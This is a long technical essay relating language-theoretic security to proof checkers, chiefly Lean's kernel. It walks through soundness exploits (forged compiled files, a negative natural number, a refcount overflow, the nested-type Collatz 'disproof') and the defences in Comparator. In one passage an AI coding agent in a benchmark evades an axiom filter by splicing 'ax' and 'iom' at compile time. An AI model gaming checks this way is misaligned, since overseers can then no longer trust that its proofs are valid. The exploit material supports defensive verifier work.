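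On the second point, Bratus and colleagues searched the public database of vulnerabilities and found 850 entries for the document format XML and 96 for JSON. Unlike JSON, XML allows a document to define abbreviations that the parser expands before it has validated the document, and to fetch text from other computers. These features may explain the difference, although the counts are not adjusted for how widely or how long people had used each format. A third format, ASN.1, is an awkward case for LangSec. It separates the description of the data from its encoding, and people expected tools to generate safe parsers from the descriptions. But Bratus and colleagues found 95 entries for it and concluded that code generation had brought no comparable gain in security.

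Microsoft has since had more success with generated parsers. Microsoft Research's *EverParse* describes a tool that turns a programmer's description of a message format into C code, with machine-checked proofs about that code. In the article's example, a size field with a value of at most 1,024 gives the exact number of bytes that the messages after it must fill. The generated function returns true if the input fits the description and false otherwise. The proofs also guarantee that it never reads outside the input or reads a byte twice. Reading a byte twice is dangerous when the sender shares the memory, because the sender could change the byte after it passes the check.

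The parsers protect Hyper-V, the part of Windows that runs virtual machines. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and Rastogi, 2022) describes a year of use in the Windows kernel, where generated code had replaced handwritten parsers for nearly 100 messages in four protocols. According to slides from a later meeting of the IETF, which sets Internet standards, the code now validates every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's cloud. About 6,000 lines of description produce 30,000 lines of C, and checking the proofs takes 82 seconds. Microsoft Research noticed no loss of speed and could remove some redundant checks from the old code.

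The proofs establish that the code matches the description, but a person still has to write the description correctly. Some of Hyper-V's formats were proprietary and had changed over many years, so the team first had to work out what the formats were. *3DGen* (2024), which uses AI to help write such descriptions, notes that most formats exist only as prose, diagrams and sample code. Its example is Linux's TCP header parser, which contained a memory error for nearly 20 years before a patch in 2019.

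EverParse also departs from the LangSec rules in two ways. To save time, the Hyper-V code validates each packet layer by layer as it processes it, instead of checking the whole packet first. The formats also contain length fields, which Sassaman and colleagues would class as context-sensitive. Microsoft's experience is good evidence for using precise format descriptions and generated, proven parsers. It is weaker evidence about whether a format must stay below a certain level of the Chomsky hierarchy, because a proof can replace the equivalence test that the limit was meant to preserve.

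Validation overhead is still an obstacle elsewhere. At the LangSec workshop in May 2026, J. Peter Brady and Sean Smith reported that full validation at every function boundary adds enough overhead to deter adoption. They proposed a program analysis that skips checks on values that have not changed since they were last checked.

### Two languages in one proof file

Sassaman and colleagues had network protocols in mind, so applying their rules to proof files is an inference. Work that combines the two fields has often used proof checkers to support language-theoretic security instead. At the same 2026 workshop, Hugo O'Connor presented a language for messages between AI agents that stays deterministic context-free even when agents extend it, and used Lean to check the safety properties of the extensions.

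*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* splits the correctness of a message into two questions: whether the message follows the grammar, and whether it then causes a valid change of state in the program. This distinction fits proof files well. The grammar determines which texts are well-formed lists of declarations and terms. The second question is whether each declaration leads from one legitimate environment to another, which it does only if its proof is correct.

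The grammar can be very simple. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which describes a Lean checker written in Lean, models the logic with six kinds of term: variables, universes, named constants, functions, applications of a function to an argument, and "for all" types. The kernel's own data type has twelve kinds, including literals for numbers and text. A deterministic stack machine can parse all of these terms if each one is fully parenthesized.

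The set of valid proofs is far more complex, even in the toy checker with the modus ponens rule. To apply the rule to "A implies B" and A, the checker must confirm that the two copies of A are identical. A context-free grammar cannot require that two arbitrarily long pieces of text match, or that a proof cite only theorems from earlier in the file. Every grammar that LangSec recommends will therefore accept many incorrect proofs.

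This doesn't violate the LangSec rules. Momot and colleagues exclude checksums and digital signatures from the grammar because including them would complicate the parser for no benefit. The parser checks that the signature field is well formed, and the program verifies the signature afterwards. Proof checking could also happen after parsing. But verifying a signature means running one fixed algorithm, and the computation it needs grows predictably with the length of the message, whereas the computation a proof checker needs depends on the format of the proof.

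### How much work a step leaves to the checker

Metamath is a proof language that spells out nearly everything. Each step cites an axiom or an earlier theorem. The checker substitutes formulas for the variables in that axiom or theorem and compares the result, symbol by symbol, with what the proof requires. It does not search or evaluate functions, but the formulas can still become long. A compressed proof may use one formula twice to build the next, and after 30 such steps the last formula contains about a billion copies of the first. A checker avoids this if it stores the repeated part once and refers to it each time.

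Checking a certificate from a SAT solver takes slightly more work. These solvers look for a way to make a list of conditions true, where each condition is a set of alternatives. For example, no choice of *a* and *b* satisfies all four of the conditions "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*", "not *a* or *b*", and "not *a* or not *b*". A certificate for this needs two lines. The first line is "*a*". To check it, the checker assumes that *a* is false. The first condition then forces *b* to be true and the second forces it to be false, so *a* must be true. The second line states a contradiction, which the checker confirms in the same way from the other two conditions. Real certificates can have millions of lines, but the conditions collected so far limit the work needed to check each one. Some formats also list which conditions to use and in what order, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

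Lean and Rocq let a proof term omit such steps. The earlier proof of 1 + 1 = 2 cites only the rule that anything equals itself, and the kernel works out the sum. The kernel also evaluates functions that the sender has defined, so testing definitional equality can mean running the sender's program. Mathematicians use this deliberately in a technique called proof by reflection. For example, someone can write a function that tests whether a number is prime and prove once that the function is correct. They can then prove that a particular number is prime by having the kernel run the function. The proof term stays short however long the function takes to run. Rocq can compile the function to machine code to make it faster.

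van den Berg and den Besten (2021), in *Quadratic type checking for objective type theory*, discuss how bad this can get. They cite a theorem by Richard Statman about the typed lambda calculus, the small functional language at the core of such systems. It implies that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^*n*)), limits the time needed to compare two terms of length *n*. Their example uses the Ackermann function *A*, which grows extremely fast. The proof term consists of the rule that anything equals itself, and the claim is

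*A*(3, 2^65536 − 3) = *A*(4, 3).

Proving this on paper takes two lines, because *A*(4, 3) is by definition *A*(3, *A*(4, 2)), and *A*(4, 2) equals 2^65536 − 3. Most proof checkers would try to compute both sides and would not finish before the end of the universe, even though the claim is true and they would be following their rules correctly.

Incorrect proofs can be worse because a checker given a wrong term may go on reducing with no end in sight, as Herman Geuvers and Freek Wiedijk observed in a passage quoted by van den Berg and den Besten. Whether a proof is correct is decidable in theory, but in practice the user only gets an answer when it is. If a service accepts proofs from strangers, a check that runs for a long time could mean a difficult proof, a mistake or an attempt to waste the service's time.

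Van den Berg and den Besten propose making the sender write down every computation step as an explicit equation in the proof term. They prove that checking then takes time at most proportional to the square of the input's length. A checker can use this bound as a time limit and reject any input that exceeds it. The terms become longer because each step adds text, and the logic becomes weaker, although they expect it to suffice for constructive mathematics. In LangSec terms, requiring explicit equations removes the computing power from the input language.

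### Is a proof term as dangerous as a smart contract?

LangSec warns most strongly about input that contains programs, and its standard example is Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose contracts are programs. In 2016 someone drained an investment fund called the DAO with a contract that passed every validity check. Ethereum charged a fee, called gas, for each operation, but Momot and colleagues note that this did not limit what a program could mean. Bratus and colleagues add that no algorithm could have recognized the theft in advance, since the only general way to find out what such a program does is to run it.

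The comparison with Ethereum only partly fits. A function inside a proof term cannot move money or open files. When the kernel evaluates it, it uses time and memory and returns a value, and the rules of the logic determine which value is correct. A limit on running time therefore protects a proof checker more than gas protected Ethereum. But the sender can still run the kernel's evaluator at length on chosen inputs, and can reach every shortcut that the developers added for speed.

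Evaluation also makes it hard to follow the rule about recognizing input before acting on it. According to Carneiro, the kernel's evaluation function is guaranteed to return a correct result only for terms that are already well typed. The type inference function has a fast mode that relies on the same assumption. Yet the kernel often has to evaluate part of a declaration to find out whether the rest is well typed. It therefore cannot check the whole declaration before computing with it, as the Recognizer pattern would require, but it can check each part before evaluating that part. If it evaluates a part before checking it, or uses the fast mode on an unchecked part, it has the same weakness as a shotgun parser.

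### An equality that no program can decide

The Ackermann example would eventually finish, but no program can decide every question of definitional equality that Lean's rules allow. Carneiro sketched a proof of this in slides for a July 2024 talk.

The argument uses recursion along an ordering. An element is "accessible" if every element before it is accessible, which implies that no endless chain of earlier and earlier elements starts from it. A function may call itself on earlier and earlier elements as long as it carries a proof that the current one is accessible. If the whole numbers are ordered with larger numbers first, so that 1 comes before 0, 2 before 1, and so on, then no number is accessible. But a theorem can assume anything, even something false, so let *h* be an assumed proof that 0 is accessible.

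For any computer program *M*, we can define a function *f* so that *f*(*n*) is *f*(*n* + 1) if *M* runs for at least *n* steps, and 0 otherwise. Evaluating *f*(0) follows *M* step by step. Normally the assumption *h* would block the computation, because the recursion has to take the proof apart and an assumption has no parts. But Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal, so *h* is equal to a proof that does have the right form, and the rules permit each step.

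*f*(0) is definitionally equal to 0 if *M* stops, but if *M* runs forever, the unfolding never reaches 0. (One line of the slides reverses these cases, but the definition of *f* gives them as stated here.) A procedure that always decided definitional equality would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

The kernel doesn't try. Because *h* is only an assumption, it treats *f*(0) as fully computed and reports that the two sides differ. Carneiro calls this an underapproximation because terms the kernel reports as equal are equal under Lean's rules, but it misses some equalities. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* calls a parser sound if it accepts only strings in its language, complete if it accepts all of them, and terminating if it always stops. In these terms, Lean's kernel is designed to be sound but not complete.

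It does not always terminate either. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a term that Lean's rules reduce forever, and Carneiro shows that this can affect comparisons between ordinary numbers. The official kernel has timeouts and depth limits, though not in every part. Carneiro's checker counts nested calls of its main functions and stops with an error after 1,000, a limit high enough to check all of Lean's mathematical library.

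Because of this incompleteness, Lean's reference manual describes definitional equality as "reflexive and symmetric, but not transitive". The kernel may accept that *x* equals *y* and that *y* equals *z* but reject that *x* equals *z*, because it would have to find *y* by itself. Users rarely notice, and they can help by adding the intermediate term to the proof. Developers have to be more careful, since code that assumes transitivity can go wrong. A bug of this sort in the kernel's cache led to a proof of `False` before Lean 4.34.0 fixed it.

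The gap also affects the LangSec rule that all readers should agree. Lean's test *corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc* gives checkers a case like the one above, with the middle term missing. Of 36 checkers and variants, 34 had the same result as the official kernel, and one ran out of time. But the test's expected result is "either", so a checker that accepted the proof would also be right, and two Lean checkers can disagree about a file without either having a bug. Momot and colleagues would presumably call this an incomplete specification, and it is hard to see how to complete it. Checkers could not meet a requirement to accept everything that Lean's rules allow, and requiring them to copy the official kernel's omissions would make its implementation details part of the standard.

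### A numeral that fills 128 MB

Arithmetic is the simplest example of how a short proof can require a large computation. In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another number, so 5 is the successor function applied five times to zero. Computing this way would be too slow for large numbers. Carneiro notes that Lean 4's kernel gained special arithmetic for speed. It stores numbers in binary and multiplies them with native code.

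The term 2^(2^30) has eight characters. In binary, 2^*k* is a 1 followed by *k* zeros, so this number has 2^30 + 1, or 1,073,741,825, binary digits. Storing them at eight digits per byte takes one bit more than 128 MB, if a megabyte is 2^20 bytes. In decimal, the number has about 323 million digits. Replacing the 30 with 40 keeps the term at eight characters and raises the memory to 128 GB.

A sender can make a checker build the number 2^(2^30) by claiming something about it, for instance that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. This claim has a short explicit proof, because the powers of 2 leave remainders of 1, 2 and 4 in rotation when divided by 7, and 2^30 is one more than a multiple of 3. A proof by computation is even shorter to send, but the checker has to produce the whole numeral, perhaps by squaring 2 thirty times, and then divide it by 7.

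In September 2026, Lean's developers limited the numerals that the kernel computes to 128 MB, so that a short proof can no longer make it compute one of many gigabytes (change #14849, release notes for Lean 4.34.0, 2026). The number 2^(2^30) is right at this limit. Bratus and colleagues describe the same problem in XML, where a short document can expand to gigabytes through abbreviations that contain other abbreviations, an attack known as "billion laughs".

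The limit applies to each numeral, not to the total work, so a proof can still use many numerals of 100 MB or consume memory in other ways. The AI-written proof about divisors that needed 17.8 GB concerned only numbers below 1,000, so the new limit would probably not have stopped it. Users with a legitimate need for larger numerals can raise the limit with the environment variable `LEAN_NAT_MAX_SIZE`. This is sensible for mathematicians, but two copies of the same checker can then produce different results on the same proof if their settings differ.

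Fast arithmetic also adds to the code that users have to trust. The same release requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, the library that Lean normally uses for large numbers, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. Heavy memory use can also threaten soundness. Exploiting one soundness bug fixed in 4.34.0 required at least 18 GB of free memory to make a counter inside Lean overflow.

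## Malformed objects and memory corruption inside the checker

The LangSec rules assume that a program parses the bytes it receives, but Lean does almost no parsing when it loads its own compiled `.olean` files. These files have the same layout as objects in memory, so Lean maps each one in as a continuous block, adjusts pointers into other files, and treats the first object as whatever type the calling code expects. According to Lean's documentation, the caller is responsible for getting this type right. A wrong type causes undefined behavior, meaning the program may do anything.

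The objects in the block refer to one another by memory address. In *Lean.CompactedRegion memory management*, Breitner (2023) asked whether the developers had considered relative positions, which would let Lean load a file at any address. Sebastian Ullrich, who designed Lean 4 with de Moura, replied that files were unlikely to collide in a 64-bit address space and that the extra calculations weren't worth it. This is a sensible choice for files that nobody has tampered with, because Lean can start using Mathlib, its main mathematical library, without rebuilding any objects.

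A forged file, however, can contain a pointer to any place in memory, and Lean will follow it. An attacker can also put false values into ordinary fields. Every Lean expression stores a hash code, a short number computed from its contents, and the kernel's equality test relies on this number without recomputing it. Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, wrote in January 2026 that he was almost willing to bet that someone could exploit an expression with a false hash code. The day before, another user had shown that a single malformed number was enough for an exploit.

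### A natural number below zero

In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, James Hanson (2026) posted a few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepted it, and so did lean4checker and SafeVerify, the two tools people used to recheck suspicious proofs. Both tools replay the declarations in a compiled file through the kernel.

Hanson used an "unsafe" cast, an instruction to treat an object as having a different type, to relabel the integer −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, even though natural numbers cannot be negative. Ordinary source text would never have brought this object to the kernel, so a short metaprogram placed it in a definition and submitted the definition directly. The kernel accepted the definition because it treats any number literal as a natural number.

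The proof then compared the number with 2^63 − 1. The kernel does such comparisons with fast built-in arithmetic to save time. It accepted that Hanson's number was neither at most 2^63 − 1 nor greater than 2^63 − 1. This is a contradiction, because every natural number must be one or the other, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. When Hanson had Lean list the axioms the proof used, the list contained one standard axiom.

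The choice of 2^63 − 1 suggests why the two answers differed. Lean stores natural numbers up to this size directly in a machine word and larger ones as separate objects. A separate object is normally larger than any number stored directly, so Lean can compare the two without reading the object's value. This shortcut probably produced the first answer. For the second, Lean's definition of "less than" adds one to 2^63 − 1, and the result is also stored as a separate object. Lean then had to compare the actual values, one of which was negative.

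In Dullien's terms, a checker whose memory holds a negative natural number is in a weird state, because the intended machine has no such number. The two comparisons are instructions for the weird machine. The arithmetic code worked correctly on every natural number that Lean can construct.

Hanson was unsure whether to call this a soundness bug. When Rute asked if the proof was valid, he replied, "It's a valid proof in the same sense that missingno is a real pokemon." (MissingNo is a glitch that players of the early Pokémon games could catch.) The case exposed both people who relied on lean4checker and services built on SafeVerify, including TheoremMarketplace, which offered bounties for proofs. Hanson thought someone could in principle have used his trick to collect the bounties, but the site was running on play money because Vadim Fomin, who was responsible for it, had not been confident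 that it was robust.

SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours. The tool was meant to reject any file with unsafe definitions, but it looked for them after replaying the file, and the replay skips them, so it found none. The developer moved the check before the replay. This catches the way Hanson made the number, but someone who writes a compiled file by hand could include a negative number without any unsafe definition. By June, *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman et al., 2026) listed stronger safeguards in SafeVerify and similar tools, such as rebuilding expressions and looking for suspicious number literals.

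### Can the kernel defend itself?

SafeVerify's developer considered the case a bug in Lean and argued that if the kernel has its own fast arithmetic, that arithmetic should be robust. Hanson suspected that checking every declaration for malformed objects would make the kernel too slow.

Böving called the natural numbers a red herring. In his view, everyday Lean is a fast path for well-meaning users. Its kernel is fast because it assumes that only Lean's legal constructors have built the objects it receives. Without that assumption, he wrote, the problems are systemic and probably unfixable, or at least very hard to fix. No kernel can test every pointer before following it, and an attacker who can place arbitrary data in a program's memory has already done much of the work of taking it over. He suspected that the same was true of Rocq, whose kernel is written in OCaml and makes the same assumption,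 but he did not demonstrate an attack on it.

His argument is convincing for pointers, because a program can't efficiently tell a valid address from a forged one. It is less convincing for Hanson's number, because a test for a minus sign would have stopped that attack, although another attacker could still have used a false hash code.

Vlad Tsyrklevich questioned whether any of this mattered outside AI companies. He was more worried about his own computer. To read a Lean proof properly, people open it in an editor, which runs the code in it, so an attacker who compromised one contributor could reach the reviewers of Mathlib. Böving agreed that this was a fair concern. He said strict checking was meant for uses such as automated competitions, and was also partly marketing, because it gave Lean's developers an answer to people who claimed online that Lean was broken. A stricter checker makes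 the checker's verdict more reliable, but it doesn't protect reviewers from malicious code that runs when they open a file.

### Comparator, step by step

Böving had anticipated attacks of this kind. In October 2025, he described the tool that became Comparator in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion started by Rute (2025). The tool takes two files, a challenge file and a submission. The user writes the challenge file, which states the theorem, and Comparator relies on it completely. Böving told users to regard the submission as "arbitrarily evil". The *Comparator* README does not mention LangSec, so the links below to LangSec's rules are an inference.

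Comparator first compiles both files in a sandbox called landrun. Submitted code can read the disk, but it has no network access and can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device directory. Lean source is a full programming language, so Comparator can't follow LangSec's advice to keep the input language simple. The sandbox instead applies the other half of that principle, treating computing power as a privilege, by limiting what the program can do while it runs.

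The export step runs in a separate process, also in the sandbox, which loads each compiled file and writes its declarations out as text. This process follows the sender's pointers, so a forged file might take it over. But a hijacked exporter can affect Comparator only by sending it text, and Comparator does not rely on that text being accurate. This is why the guide *Export format* says that users need not trust the exporter.

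The text follows a written specification, as LangSec recommends. Each part of a term has its own line of JSON and refers to other parts by number. In a *Lean Kernel Arena* discussion opened by Breitner (2026), Hanson gave the example of a basic fact about addition whose export, including everything it depends on, is 572 lines long. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, all of Mathlib takes up 112.1 million lines and 5.9 GB. The format contains no memory addresses, hash codes or executable code, so a sender cannot forge them.

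In the parse step, Comparator reads the text and builds new objects with Lean's ordinary constructors. This step is the closest to the Recognizer pattern, and Hanson's proof failed because of it. The exporter had written his number without the minus sign, as 4,294,967,296, and the parser turned this into an ordinary natural number. That number is less than 2^63 − 1, so one of the two comparisons came out differently. A strict LangSec design would have rejected the malformed number. The exporter silently replaced it with a different one, which resembles the permissive treatment of bad input that LangSec warns about. The substitution did no harm because the kernel still had to check the altered proof.

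The parser becomes part of the trusted code. A participant in Breitner's discussion pointed out that a faulty parser could change the meaning of a theorem.

Comparator checks that the submission proves the theorem in the challenge file, and that every definition used in the statement is the same in both. It requires an exact match and does not compute anything, so a submission that redefines `+` fails. The corresponding LangSec principle is that everyone who reads a message must interpret it identically.

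When Böving presented the tool, Joseph Myers asked about a submission that tampers with Lean's prelude, the basic definitions that every file normally imports. Böving conceded that such an attack could work in principle if the challenge did not use the altered part. According to the current README, the comparison always includes the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially, whether or not they appear in the theorem.

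Comparator collects every axiom that the proof depends on and rejects any that the user has not allowed. This follows the rule of defining acceptable input instead of filtering out bad input. A filter on the source text is weaker, as Xin and colleagues describe. In the benchmark FormalQualBench, an AI coding agent submitted a file that joined "ax" and "iom" while Lean was compiling it, so the word "axiom" never appeared in the file. The exported declarations still include the added axiom.

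**Replay.** Finally, the kernel checks the submission's declarations from the beginning, including those from the library. This corresponds to verifying a signature after parsing.

This last step runs inside Comparator's own process, outside the sandbox. The README argues that this is safe because the worst outcome is a wrongly accepted proof, which a separate process would not prevent. That is true of errors in the kernel's logic, but less clearly true of memory corruption, which has often let attackers run their own code in other software. Böving wanted to move the replay into a separate process, but Lean's memory management made this difficult. Users can also have Comparator run nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust by Chris Bailey.

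### How many kernel bugs the text format stops

In July 2026, Patrick Hulin's bug tested this design again. While the kernel checks the body of a function, it replaces the parameter with a temporary "free variable", which no finished declaration should contain. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents it does not unfold. A metaprogram could exploit this to prove `False`. The Lean Language Reference states that Comparator was not affected, presumably because the export format cannot represent a free variable.

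*Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release notes of August 10, provides a larger sample of six fixes for actual or possible soundness bugs and states whether each bug affected users of Comparator. Four did not. The other two also worked through the text format. One of these was the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) had already warned that Comparator offered no protection against it.

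This is a good result for a tool whose core logic was originally 176 lines long, by Böving's count. But six bugs are a small sample, and they come from one summer when people were looking hard for kernel bugs.

Comparator's guarantee also requires that the user has not compiled the submission beforehand, since its code might have altered the challenge file. The sandbox must work too, and the recommended command includes a workaround for a hole in landrun that Linux 7.1 will close. Rute added that many challenge files will contain mistakes and that many proofs never had one.

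### The cost of strict checking

Checking a proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on Böving's machine. He thought this was acceptable for a final check but too slow for training. Jannis Limperg explained that during reinforcement learning, expensive processors sit idle while the checker runs on each batch of proofs. He asked for an option to skip the library, but Böving refused because he wanted "passed Comparator" to mean only one thing.

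Xin and colleagues measured the difference on 1,000 requests from users of AXLE, their service from the company Axiom Math. They ran SafeVerify, Comparator and AXLE's fast checker, which examines the theorem's statement and axioms but does not send the proof through the kernel a second time.

| Tool | What it reads | What it sends through the kernel again | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE's checker | The environment that compilation produced | Nothing | 0.97 s |
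| lean4checker | Compiled files | The chosen modules, or all imports too in "fresh" mode | Not tested |
| SafeVerify | Compiled files | The submitted file, without its imports | 10.1 s |
| Comparator | Exported text | The submission and its imports | 95.7 s |

Comparator exceeded the ten-minute limit on 62 requests and agreed with AXLE on the other 938. SafeVerify disagreed with AXLE on seven requests, all because of how Lean names private definitions. The researchers found no request in the sample that fooled AXLE, but they give an example that would. It resembles the unchecked proof of `False` that Limperg posted in 2023.

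AXLE's tradeoff seems reasonable for checking a cooperative user's work. The agreement is weaker evidence about a model in training, which may learn tricks that do not appear in past requests.

### Faults below the kernel

Exporting a proof as text removes malformed objects, but the kernel still has to process the proof. It does this with Lean's runtime (the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs) and a library for large numbers, both of which have had faults.

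The most serious fault was in reference counting. Each Lean object stores a count of the references to it, and when the count reaches zero, the runtime frees the object's memory for reuse. The count had 32 bits and no protection against overflow. An attacker could create enough references to one object to make the count wrap around, and the runtime could then free the object while the kernel was still using it. The kernel would then read whatever next occupied that memory as if it were the old object. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists the fix as change #14838 and states that an attacker could extend this fault into a proof of `False`.

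The attack's threshold of 18 GB of free memory makes sense if the counter is signed, because it would then become negative after 2^31 − 1 references, and that many eight-byte pointers take up about 17.2 GB. A laptop with 16 GB would have been safe only because it had too little memory, while the large machines that check very long proofs were exposed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fault with the company's internal models. According to Lean's later release notes, it matters for proofs from untrusted sources and requires deliberately constructed input. Nanoda was not affected because it does not use Lean's runtime. The fix makes the count "sticky", so an object whose count overflows stays in memory permanently, which wastes a little memory but prevents the runtime from freeing the object too early.

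The GMP bugs that led Lean to require version 6.3.0 of that library (change #14833) are a less definite case. Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2, inherited from an old set of packages chosen for compatibility, so many people who had simply downloaded Lean were exposed. The notes for 4.33.1 do not include a false theorem proved this way, so it is unclear how easily someone could have exploited the old version. Comparator with only the official kernel would have used the same arithmetic. A checker with a different arithmetic library would have caught the error, which is a good reason to run one that does not use GMP.

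### When compiled code and the kernel disagree

Lean also has an official way to bypass the kernel's evaluator. The tactic `native_decide` compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. This is much faster than evaluation in the kernel, but the proof is correct only if the compiled code always gives the same answer as the definition in the logic. If they ever differ, a user can prove one answer with the kernel and the other with `native_decide`, then derive `False` from the two.

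The string-cutting bug Trail of Bits found was a difference of this kind. When the requested piece began at an enormous position far beyond the end of the string, the definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string. The nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on this contradiction. Böving opened a fix for a related memory fault about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits's report, and another developer removed the contradiction five days later.

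Irving (2025) had reported a similar case the previous October in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*. Unsigned 64-bit numbers wrap around to zero at 2^64, so subtracting 1 from zero should give 2^64 − 1. The kernel gave this result, but the compiled code gave 1. Böving fixed the bug in under five hours.

Both bugs lead to a false theorem, but only for a user who accepts the extra axiom. Lean lists this axiom when a user checks which axioms a proof uses. *SafeVerify* rejects all such proofs, and Comparator rejects them unless the user has listed the axiom as permitted. People who looked only at the blue checkmarks in their editor could have missed the axiom and accepted a false theorem.

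The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside established tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers. Unrestricted use is less trustworthy because Lean lets users supply their own compiled version of a function. In his January thread, Hanson defined a value that is true in the logic, attached compiled code that returns false, and derived `False` in three lines. Nobody regards this as a bug, but it is why strict checkers do not allow the axiom.

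### An overflow in a verified program's runtime

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, described a fault in the Lean runtime that was found while testing ordinary software. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for data under one gigabyte. The blogger had a Claude agent attack lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see if any make it fail. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

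Sixteen fuzzers executed the program 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in the runtime function that reserves space for arrays. This function adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records. For a request of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum overflows 64 bits and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger the error.

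The fuzzers also made lean-zip run out of memory. Its archive parser passed the size given in the header to the runtime without checking it against the actual length of the file. In LangSec terms, the parser acted on input before validating it. Nobody had proved anything about the parser, though verification would have helped there.

Neither fault has produced a false theorem. The overflow exposed any Lean program that let a file determine how many bytes to read, which is a more ordinary security problem than a bad proof. The post argues that it also concerns proofs, since every Lean proof assumes that the runtime is correct. Proofs checked only by the official kernel do depend on the runtime, as the reference-count bug showed four months later, but a checker written in another language does not. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026), released on April 14, fixed the overflow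 and added checks to the related size calculations, so an impossible request now ends in an out-of-memory error.

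## Well-formed declarations that the checker only partly checks

Two of the soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in version 4.33.0 could be exploited through Comparator's text format. In both cases, the sender wrote a declaration that followed the format's specification on every line, and the kernel accepted it after checking only part of it. Neither bug required a forged pointer or a negative natural number.

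Faults of this kind cluster around inductive types, because the kernel must both check a new inductive type and generate its recursor, the rule for reasoning about the type. For the natural numbers, the recursor is ordinary induction, which proves a statement about every number by proving it for zero and showing that it carries over from each number to the next. Later proofs rely on the recursor, so an error in generating it is as serious as a wrongly accepted theorem.

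### How the kernel handles a nested type

A tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees can be defined with one constructor, `node`, which turns a `List Tree` into a `Tree`. This type is nested because its own definition uses `Tree` inside another type, `List`.

The kernel's basic rules for inductive types don't cover nesting. A comment in its source code, quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive, describes the workaround. The kernel creates an auxiliary declaration containing the original type and copies of the types it is nested in. For the tree, it makes a copy of `List` that can hold only trees. The tree and the copy then refer to each other in a way that the basic rules allow, and the kernel checks the pair. Afterwards it replaces the copy with `List Tree`, so the finished recursor contains `List Tree`.

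This translation can drop part of a declaration before the kernel checks it. Suppose each value of type `Labeled A b` contains one value of type `A`, and the label `b` is a phantom parameter, meaning that it appears only in the name of the type. If the definition of `Tree` mentions `Labeled Tree b`, the kernel's copy has a constructor that takes a tree, and `b` occurs nowhere in the copy. The kernel accepts the copy and puts back `Labeled Tree b` without ever checking `b`, which could be nonsense.

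### The Collatz "disproof"

Ramana Kumar's repository of July 25, 2026 exploited this gap with a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof was wrong, but the kernel accepted it.

De Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, gives the sequence of events. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a small proof of `False` and opened issue #14576. The developers pushed a fix, #14577, one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements before they merged it. The release notes for version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, are also dated July 28.

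The reduced proof is now a test in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public suite that runs Lean checkers on valid and invalid proofs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the unchecked argument contains a malformed projection. A projection extracts a numbered field from a structure, which is a record with a fixed list of fields. This one extracts the first field of a structure `C` from a value of an unrelated structure, `W`. A hash collision, in which two different terms have the same hash code, hides the mismatch. A sender can then use the resulting type to prove `False` without any axioms.

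Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, an advisory on the Openwall list, attributed the bug to the kernel's failure to verify that projections inside nested types named the right structure. The Arena describes the projection as merely the payload, which fits the fix better, because #14577 makes the kernel type-check the arguments of the nested type whatever they contain. If the developers had repaired only projections, a sender could have hidden some other ill-typed term in the same place. One advantage of Kumar's payload was that a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda also accepted it.

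Brossard confirmed that the usual precautions gave little protection. He proved that 0 = 1 on Lean 4.31.0 with the kernel's strictest setting. Lean reported that the proof used no axioms, and the replay tool also accepted it. He rated the bug's severity 7.1 out of 10 and classified it as type confusion and improper input validation, two standard categories of software weakness. He also noted that the Lean project had not published a security policy or enabled private vulnerability reports on GitHub.

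The kernel checked one representation of the type and used another. The code that checked the auxiliary declaration depended on everything in the original reappearing in the copy, and nothing tested this. The Android bug in LangSec's list, where the signature checker and the installer read the input differently, has the same structure, except that in Lean both components were parts of a single kernel. "Improper input validation" is LangSec's subject, but Brossard does not mention LangSec, so the comparison is an inference.

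According to the postmortem, Lean's elaborator checks these arguments and catches the ill-typed term, so a sender could reach the bug only by using a metaprogram to pass a declaration directly to the kernel. This helps explain how the bug lasted through years of use, since the elaborator would have stopped any faulty declaration that an ordinary user wrote by accident.

The first fix did not cover a related case. Arthur Adjedj pointed out that an argument can be well typed but still wrong. In Lean, a parameter must stay the same wherever the type refers to itself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* has a type `E w` whose constructor mentions `E` applied to a fixed value instead of `w`, inside another type that stores nothing. Type-checking the argument does not catch this. An older check would reject the declaration if the surrounding type stored an `E`.

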